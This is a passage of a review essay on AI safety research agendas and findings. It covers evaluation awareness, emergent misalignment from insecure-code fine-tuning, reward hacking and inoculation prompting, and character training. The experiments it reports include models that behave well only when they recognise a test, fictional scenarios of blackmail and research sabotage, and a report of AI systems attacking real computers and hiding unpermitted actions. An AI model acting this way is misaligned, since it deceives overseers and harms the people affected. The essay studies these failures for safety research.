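The second priority is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers, but anyone who downloads the parameters can turn the filters off or train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Removing dangerous material from the original training data works better.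 In one experiment, this made a model more than ten times as resistant as other methods did to relearning about biological hazards, but nobody yet knows which kinds of knowledge it works for.

The third priority is tests that still work on models that can tell they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of $0.2 \times 5\% = 1\%$. A longer test would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. In a real evaluation, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often stated that it was being tested, and concluded that its own test results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The contributors add that developers increasingly use AI systems to run safety tests on other AI systems, which makes it harder for people to know whether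 the oversight works.

This negotiated text includes a few awkward remarks. It warns against "safetywashing", meaning research that people justify as safety work although it has no net benefit for safety. Its example is scalable oversight, because a method for supervising very capable systems also helps a company build systems that people can't reliably monitor. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advised against safety research that makes models more capable.

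The contributors also think existing methods could have prevented some recent incidents. On sexual images of children, for instance, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Problems like this are on the list because people haven't applied the known solutions, whereas in 2016 most of the solutions didn't exist.

### Who should solve what

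*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) marks that difference in every entry. It follows the stages that other industries use to manage risk, from planning to mitigation, and ends each part with a list of open problems. It labels each problem by who is best placed to work on it, and by whether experts disagree about the science, AI fits badly with established risk management, or people are failing to apply something already agreed.

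Ziosi and colleagues ask how to tie AI companies' criteria for acceptable risk to actual harm, and label this problem a conflict with established risk management. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An airline that flies a million hours a year should therefore expect at most one such failure in 1,000 years. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which set out what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Such a threshold indicates that harm is possible, but not how likely or severe it is.

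They assign the problem to developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, academic researchers in three fields, and affected members of the public. Naming these groups is more useful than addressing everyone, but with so many responsible, each could reasonably wait for the others to act.

The labels for type can also be questioned. Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds compared with some baseline, such as the company's previous model. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by

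$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6,$$

although every one of them passed. Ziosi and colleagues describe this danger and label it a shortcoming in implementation, their category for cases where consensus already exists. But they also report that companies have no shared baseline, which looks more like missing consensus.

Even so, the labels are more informative than an ordinary list. Ziosi and colleagues class five of the ten planning-stage problems as conflicts with established risk management and five as shortcomings in implementation. They class none as a lack of scientific consensus, so a laboratory experiment alone would probably not settle any of them. They also warn that a short section isn't necessarily good news, since it may list few problems because nobody understands the topic well enough to state them.

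### Openness as a safety measure

Advocates of open models wrote a list of their own. Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco in November 2024, after a working group had spent six weeks on a background paper. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report the outcome, which also fed into France's AI summit in February 2025. Their five priorities are:

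- ways for affected communities to take part
- content filters that will keep up with new uses
- safety tools that the whole open ecosystem can share
- stronger safeguards for agents
- broader classifications of harm

The contributors in Singapore treated open weights mainly as a risk to manage, though they acknowledged benefits for research. François and colleagues argue that openness can make AI safer. Outsiders can inspect an open model, and a hospital can download one, test it, and keep using that version without the risk that the supplier will change it. Filters built by an English-speaking company may work poorly in other languages, but speakers of those languages can adapt an open filter themselves.

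Both positions are reasonable, and they differ partly because they focus on different users. François and colleagues concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They left highly capable attackers for a separate discussion, although they say they considered omitted risks when they wrote the wider agenda. The case against releasing a model's weights is strongest for attackers who know how to retrain it, while the case for release is strongest for the ordinary developers François and colleagues had in mind.

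They also criticise earlier work for defining safety too narrowly. They cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example, because it defines safety as the prevention of accidents, and they prefer to define it broadly as the absence of harm to people or the environment. In their view, nobody can establish that an AI system is safe without considering a particular use. They compare this with cars, where a safety standard may protect only the driver or also pedestrians, and where people can disagree about whether air pollution is a safety issue. They argue that many discussions of AI safety concentrate on the user and neglect people who never use the system but are affected by its decisions, such as those denied benefits by an algorithm.

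### What is lost as lists grow

Anwar and colleagues cover more topics, including, in some form, all six that Amodei and colleagues set aside in 2016. A long list with many contributors also has more authority. A government that wants to support safety research can point to priorities that both American and Chinese researchers accepted, without taking a side in the field's disputes.

However, the agreement is less independent than the number of authors suggests. Stephen Casper led the 2023 list and co-wrote the 2024 list, both Singapore editions and the risk-management list. The Singapore committee also used the 2024 list as a source. The lists name the same problems partly because the same people wrote them and read each other's work. This is normal in a small field, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among five independent lists would be.

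Research problems become harder to rank as more people have to agree on the ranking. The 2026 Singapore edition acknowledges that its contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise its research objectives. Critch's 2020 scores were his alone, so Christiano and Shah could say exactly where they disagreed. An unranked list gives critics much less to dispute and is less helpful to a student who can work on only one problem.

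The problems have also become harder to test. The 2016 oversight experiment came with exact conditions and a standard of comparison, whereas the 2026 Singapore edition calls only for better real-time monitoring of agents. A researcher must still decide which agents to monitor, what counts as misbehaviour, and how many false alarms are tolerable, so two teams could each report success on completely different tests. A long list can still include problems specific enough to test. The question about contaminated tests comes from a list of more than 200, and a researcher can test a method by planting known questions in a model's training data and counting how many the method finds.

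## Misalignment as inconsistency or as learned character

Outer and inner alignment failures both involve a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Two newer framings come from experiments on language models. One starts from the observation that a model may fail differently each time it attempts the same task. The other treats training as shaping a character, so what a model learns from one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

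### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Their method is to give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is the model's answer and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many attempts, then

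$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10.

| Model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
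| 8 and 12 equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The model that always outputs 12 and the one that alternates between 8 and 12 have the same error, but they need different remedies. Averaging several answers helps the alternating model, because its mistakes cancel out, but not the one that always outputs 12. If each of the alternating model's answers is an independent random choice between 8 and 12, averaging eight of them cuts the variance from 4 to 0.5.

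Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so for those questions Hägele and colleagues used an equivalent formula for probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They used two multiple-choice tests (GPQA for graduate-level science and MMLU for general knowledge), real programming problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives.

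On all of these, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

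The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend is noisy.

In a separate toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues deliberately trained something like a mesa-optimiser. They trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

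Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In their summary for Anthropic's blog, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They also draw a conclusion about research priorities, which depends on splitting bias again:

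$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term is the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first term, but it does not correct a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues therefore want relatively more work on reward hacking and misspecified goals, and less on restraining a perfect optimiser that has a goal of its own.

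### Objections to the measure

In the most detailed criticism, a LessWrong post titled *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the paper's abstract was selective about model size, because in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or increased as models grew. One of the researchers replied that two of the three main comparisons, the toy experiment and a survey of people's opinions, did link greater intelligence to more incoherent errors. In the survey, one group ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and other groups ranked them by coherence. The survey is evidence about how people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence", but weak evidence about how AI will fail.

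RobertM also objected to the definition. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly accurate, but nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent. On pass/fail tests, the arithmetic can even make an improvement look like growing incoherence. If a model fails a test with probability $p$, then bias² is $p^2$ and variance is $p(1-p)$, which makes incoherence

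$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p.$$

A model that fails half the time scores 0.5, and a better one that fails one time in ten scores 0.9. This difference is a reason for caution when comparing models of different ability, but it does not explain the result for longer reasoning, because accuracy hardly differed between the two halves.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. They revised the blog post to clarify that they measure only the make-up of errors, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. But they defended the method, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments.

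Another disagreement is about deception. One of the researchers wrote that a deceptive model fits the framework easily because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want, which would show up as bias. That is true if the tests catch it. But a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test contributes no error, so splitting the error cannot reveal it. RobertM similarly argued that a schemer could look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

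*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that paper's finding about longer reasoning, which its researchers consider their most robust. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a longer chain can support more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

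Bias also includes ordinary ignorance. A model that always names the wrong capital city because of an error in its training data has an incoherence of 0, but nobody would say it is pursuing a wrong goal. Most of the tests that Hägele and colleagues used measure knowledge and skill, so their results are better evidence of how models make mistakes than of what models would try to do with more power.

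### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Hägele and colleagues looked at repeated attempts at one task. Other researchers have trained a model on one task and then examined its behaviour on unrelated ones. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends that result.

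Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

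Models did not become broadly misaligned in two control experiments. One trained them on secure code, and the other trained them on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code written for a class can be explained without assuming that the assistant has bad intentions, while secretly insecure code is harder to explain that way.

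A calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose someone reading the training examples thinks there is a 99% chance that the assistant is well-meaning and a 1% chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant would slip a security hole into code once in 1,000 requests, and a malicious one would do so half the time. After a single example, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to

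$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 83\%.$$

If the user had asked for insecure code to show students, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Training does not literally do this calculation, but the character framing predicts a similar effect. A model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate some of them.

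Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this inside GPT-4o. The OpenAI team first reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

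The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits this activity into separate features. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature contributes to misalignment.

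Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. A score for each answer carries far less information than 6,000 written examples, so they suspect that training draws on an idea of a bad character that the model already has. Some of their models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. In their tests, training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

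Emergent misalignment is probably more complicated than a switch from a good character to an evil one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that telling a model to play an evil persona produces a different pattern of behaviour, and presented this as evidence against a general switch.

### Misbehaviour learned from reward hacking

Developers don't normally train models to write insecure code, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. In "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking" (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the training process graded only the answer. Learning to cheat on the tasks led to broader misalignment.

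MacDiarmid and colleagues then stated in the training prompts that reward hacking was allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the broader misalignment without requiring a change to the reward. If the instructions permit an exploit, using it no longer implies that the assistant breaks rules.

Reward hacking does not always generalize this broadly. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to hack real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned on their main questions. Their strict definition of misalignment required malicious intent or the promotion of something illegal or unethical, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

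In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried an even blunter description. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out when they used the model. Misalignment fell substantially in three settings, while the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

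However, Dubiński and colleagues found that several such remedies can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They tested models with the usual questions and then with versions of those questions that resembled the training data.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% when the model must format its answer like code |
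| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% for "bored on a road trip" | 8.7% for "bored on a fishing trip" |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% when the model must format its answer like code |

The last row is a partial success, since the harmless chats left little misalignment even with the cue. The results for inoculation are more worrying. In one experiment, uninoculated models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly stopped this, but when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models even identified themselves as Hitler after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

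These experiments used small, artificial datasets, and a different model from the one being trained wrote most of the examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' model presumably learned from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues made their setup more like that, misalignment under the original inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% in GPT-4.1 and disappeared under the similar and opposite prompts they tried. Inoculation in real training may therefore work better than their other results suggest, although MacDiarmid and colleagues found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had received further safety training.

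A newer method, from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), inoculates the model at an earlier stage of training but has a similar limit. One version cut the rate of misaligned responses outside the training domain from 41% to 17%, but did not eliminate them.

### Does good character carry over too?

If narrow training can produce a broadly bad character, the right training might produce a broadly good one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured how often a model blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three fictional situations that gave it the opportunity.

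Their first attempt was to fine-tune Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists very similar temptations. This helped surprisingly little.

| Training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| The assistant resists similar temptations | 15% |
| The assistant also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same explanations | About 1% |
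| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice dataset differed most from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. It was also much smaller, with about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 85 million in the larger set of explanations. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate rose to 19%.

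Models trained on situations like the test also did worse than the advice-trained model on broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs also helped, together reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think the original models misbehaved partly because they treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to acting like the AI characters in science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario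 had a name other than Claude.

Other work also found that alignment training can generalize. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after the models had read different documents about their intended values, and the models ended up with different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

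Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, their Anthropic colleague Jack Lindsey was much less positive in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

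The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt generalised poorly, lowering the rate only from 22% to 15%. They also said they didn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement about alignment training, based on experience with more recent models. It doesn't refute any particular experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume that the best results are typical. Together with the work on conditional misalignment, it suggests that a few tests, even ones unlike the training data, are not enough to show that a model has acquired a good character.

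### What researchers would do differently

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files. Someone who thinks of misalignment as inconsistency would run the same task many times. If the agent deletes the files in 3 of 30 runs, the company could add backups, a second check before deletion, or a vote among several copies of the agent. Averaging works well for answers to questions but is much less practical once an agent has acted, because many actions cannot be undone. Reversible actions and early error correction are therefore especially valuable.

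Someone who thinks of misalignment as character would ask what else the agent does, and test it on unrelated tasks. They would look for rewarded behaviour in its training that implied carelessness or dishonesty, repeat its safety tests with cues from its training, and look inside the model for features like the toxic persona. To fix the problem, they would change what the training examples imply about the assistant, for instance by including good reasons for good actions. Anthropic already works this way to some extent. Its *Alignment* page describes developing the "ideal persona" for Claude as part of the alignment team's work.

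Both framings give researchers a reason to work on reward hacking. In Hägele and colleagues' account, a faulty reward causes the kind of error that remains as models become more capable. In the character account, a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may become less trustworthy elsewhere. The practical advice differs because telling the model in its instructions that the exploit is allowed may protect its character but leaves the faulty reward in place.

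The two framings can also describe the same behaviour differently. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever its prompt contains a certain cue, and a quarter of the prompts contain it. A researcher who doesn't know about the cue would record random failures, with an incoherence of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Sorting the prompts by whether they contain the cue removes the variance and shows that the behaviour is completely consistent. Apparent randomness is therefore a reason to look for hidden cues before treating a failure as an accident.

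## Whether the lists steer research

The list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" influenced a researcher only if, without it, they would have worked on something else or gone about the work differently. Citations don't establish this, because researchers can cite the paper in studies they would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the paper, so the evidence of influence is indirect, and most of it has other possible explanations.

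Interest in safety grew. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analysed the literature and found a significant increase in research since 2015. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of surveyed machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritise safety more, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, though the two surveys may have defined safety differently. The growth began before the 2016 list came out, while neural networks were rapidly becoming more useful, so the list can't have caused all of it.

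Individual problems are better evidence that the lists steer research. Krakovna's and Turner's measures of side effects built on ideas in the 2016 paper, and the gridworlds gave researchers environments for testing several of its problems. The paper seems to have influenced research, but mostly in a line of work that has since faded.

Human feedback had a much larger effect. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one writer's history of the field based on a hand-built database of 323 events up to June 2026, draws a clear connection from the 2016 list to the 2017 experiments on human preferences. But Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers, so the list may partly reflect work they already planned to do.

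### Safety and ethics at the conferences

Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside in 2016 as a related topic. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics research are now. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant.

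Each paper's score is the fraction of its keyword matches that are safety keywords. For example, a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Only 9.5% of papers matched both kinds of keyword. The rest were split almost equally between papers that matched only safety keywords (2,874) and papers that matched only ethics keywords (2,959).

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

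They call the remaining connections fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when the labels are shuffled, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the shortest paths between groups. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would make any two groups in the network depend on them. The division between people is also less sharp than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both subjects.

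The study can't show whether the 2016 list helped cause the separation, because its data start in 2020. The study also partly measures differences in vocabulary. Amodei explained a photo service's racist labels as distributional shift. A paper that did the same would probably count as safety research, while one that treated the labels as discrimination would count as ethics.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked what safety researchers study. They started with 2,666 papers from two academic databases and 117 more found by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them. They sorted these into eight types of risk, adapting a classification from DeepMind. The largest group was about noise and outliers in data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included papers on agents that tamper with their rewards or resist correction, as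 well as the few papers that directly discuss extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is mostly an extension of ordinary engineering, and that equating it with preventing extinction misdescribes it. Their search terms, which included "robust", probably contributed to this result. Statisticians used that word for methods that tolerate outliers long before anyone wrote about AI safety, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did exclude papers that gave no safety motivation. Their search ended on 1 November 2023 and mostly covered peer-reviewed work, so it missed many company reports and everything on forums such as LessWrong. Much of the research closest to the problem lists appears in such reports and forums.

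This classification uses only some of the 2016 categories. Unsafe exploration is still a heading, but training language models with human feedback comes under "lack of control enforcement". Amodei and colleagues might have called such training scalable oversight.

### A community that judges its own work

Publication counts are weak evidence of why people choose a problem. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* by looking at online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways to do good), longtermism and the study of existential risk have formed a single community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

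Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. A problem list is useful at every stage of such a career, since it gives the student a first project and gives the people who award grants and prizes a standard for judging the result. The 2022 competition for persuasive arguments is the kind of activity Ahmed and colleagues have in mind.

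If they are right, a problem can become popular because respected community members recommend it, without much evidence that it matters. The research can still be right, and people who share none of the community's values can check it, for example by repeating the CoinRun experiment and watching the agent run past the coin. The criticism applies more strongly to forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check in the same way and which affect which problems get money.

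Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a journalist's version of the argument. It suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths.

### Calls for proposals that are problem lists

A researcher could ignore the 2016 paper at no cost. It is harder to ignore a list that comes with a budget.

| Call | What the funder asked for | Money | Awards |
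|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Work in 21 areas, mostly on language models | About $40 million over five months | Typically $50,000 to $5 million each |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Learning systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions | $20 million | A first $10.9 million in 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Alignment and control problems, many restated for fields such as complexity theory and economics | £27 million | 60 grantees in the first announcement |

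Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) has the most detailed list of the three. It groups the 21 areas into five clusters:

- **Adversarial machine learning (5 areas):** one team tries to make a system follow its rules, and another looks for ways to make it fail.
- **Sophisticated misbehaviour (5):** for example, a model that pretends to be aligned during training.
- **Model transparency (7):** tools that use a network's internal activity to predict or change its behaviour.
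- **Trust from first principles (2):** for example, estimating how likely a model is to do something too rare to appear in tests.
- **Alternative approaches (2):** clearer thinking about the risks, and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite areas, four of them in the adversarial cluster. It also marked three areas where it would hold applications to a high standard, including both alternative approaches. A young researcher who wanted a grant in 2025 therefore had a good reason to study hidden backdoors in models instead of a new theory of alignment. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the selection favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and said it was not trying to identify the most important problems objectively.

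The call also shows how a list can be cited without having much influence. It cites Amodei and colleagues for the worry that capable systems could exploit human feedback, but none of its areas is about side effects or safe exploration. Reward hacking of human oversight has its own area, though not a starred one, and scalable oversight appears mainly as a component of tests of how well developers can control a misaligned model.

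The National Science Foundation's programme brought safety research into the ordinary system of academic grants, where professors can apply without belonging to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. But Open Philanthropy paid for part of it, so even this government programme partly reflected a private funder's priorities.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total funding.

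Eight hundred applications show that many people will describe their work in a funder's terms, but some of them would have done similar work without the call. Comparing what funded and unfunded researchers on the shortlist publish over the next few years could help show whether the funding made a difference. If the unfunded ones mostly drop their alignment projects, the money probably changed what people worked on.

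So far, growth in research has often not tracked funding. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of papers matching search terms for interpretability rises from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the database contains only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability. Papers on human feedback and related methods rise from 25 to 1,777 over the same years, and the database records no grants under that heading. These figures understate the funding, because the database misses most of what companies spend on their own researchers and about $84 million of its grants have no specific subject. Even so, human feedback appears to have spread mainly because companies found it useful.

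With evaluations, funders seem more likely to have led. Nearly all of the roughly $97 million in grants for evaluations dates from 2024 and 2025, and much of it came from new government institutes.

### When a safety score measures general ability

A company or funder that wants progress on a listed problem usually needs a benchmark, a standard test that gives each model a score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks was one of the researchers, and the project built on the 2021 list's advice to avoid safety work that mainly makes models more capable.

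They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. If $B$ is the table of scores and $PC_1$ the list of weights, then model $i$ has the capability score

$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

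| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
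| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues found the same for about half of the benchmarks they examined.

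The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of problem. Calibration, which was on the 2021 list, has a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy under one common measure, the Brier score, and 20.1% under another. For a model that gives each answer with confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$ at that confidence, a simplified Brier score is

$$\underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{refinement}},$$

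and lower is better. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. A model that always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but scores $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$. The second model looks better calibrated because it knows more.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with general capabilities, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. They are especially critical of scalable oversight, whose benchmarks they regard as just question-answering tests.

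That criticism is too broad. In a typical oversight experiment, researchers test whether a weak judge answers questions better with an AI's help than without it. The questions may come from QuALITY, but the experiment measures the judge's improvement, not the AI's own score. Ren and colleagues reply that people rarely follow rules about how to use a benchmark. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on a bias benchmark's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had intended those questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

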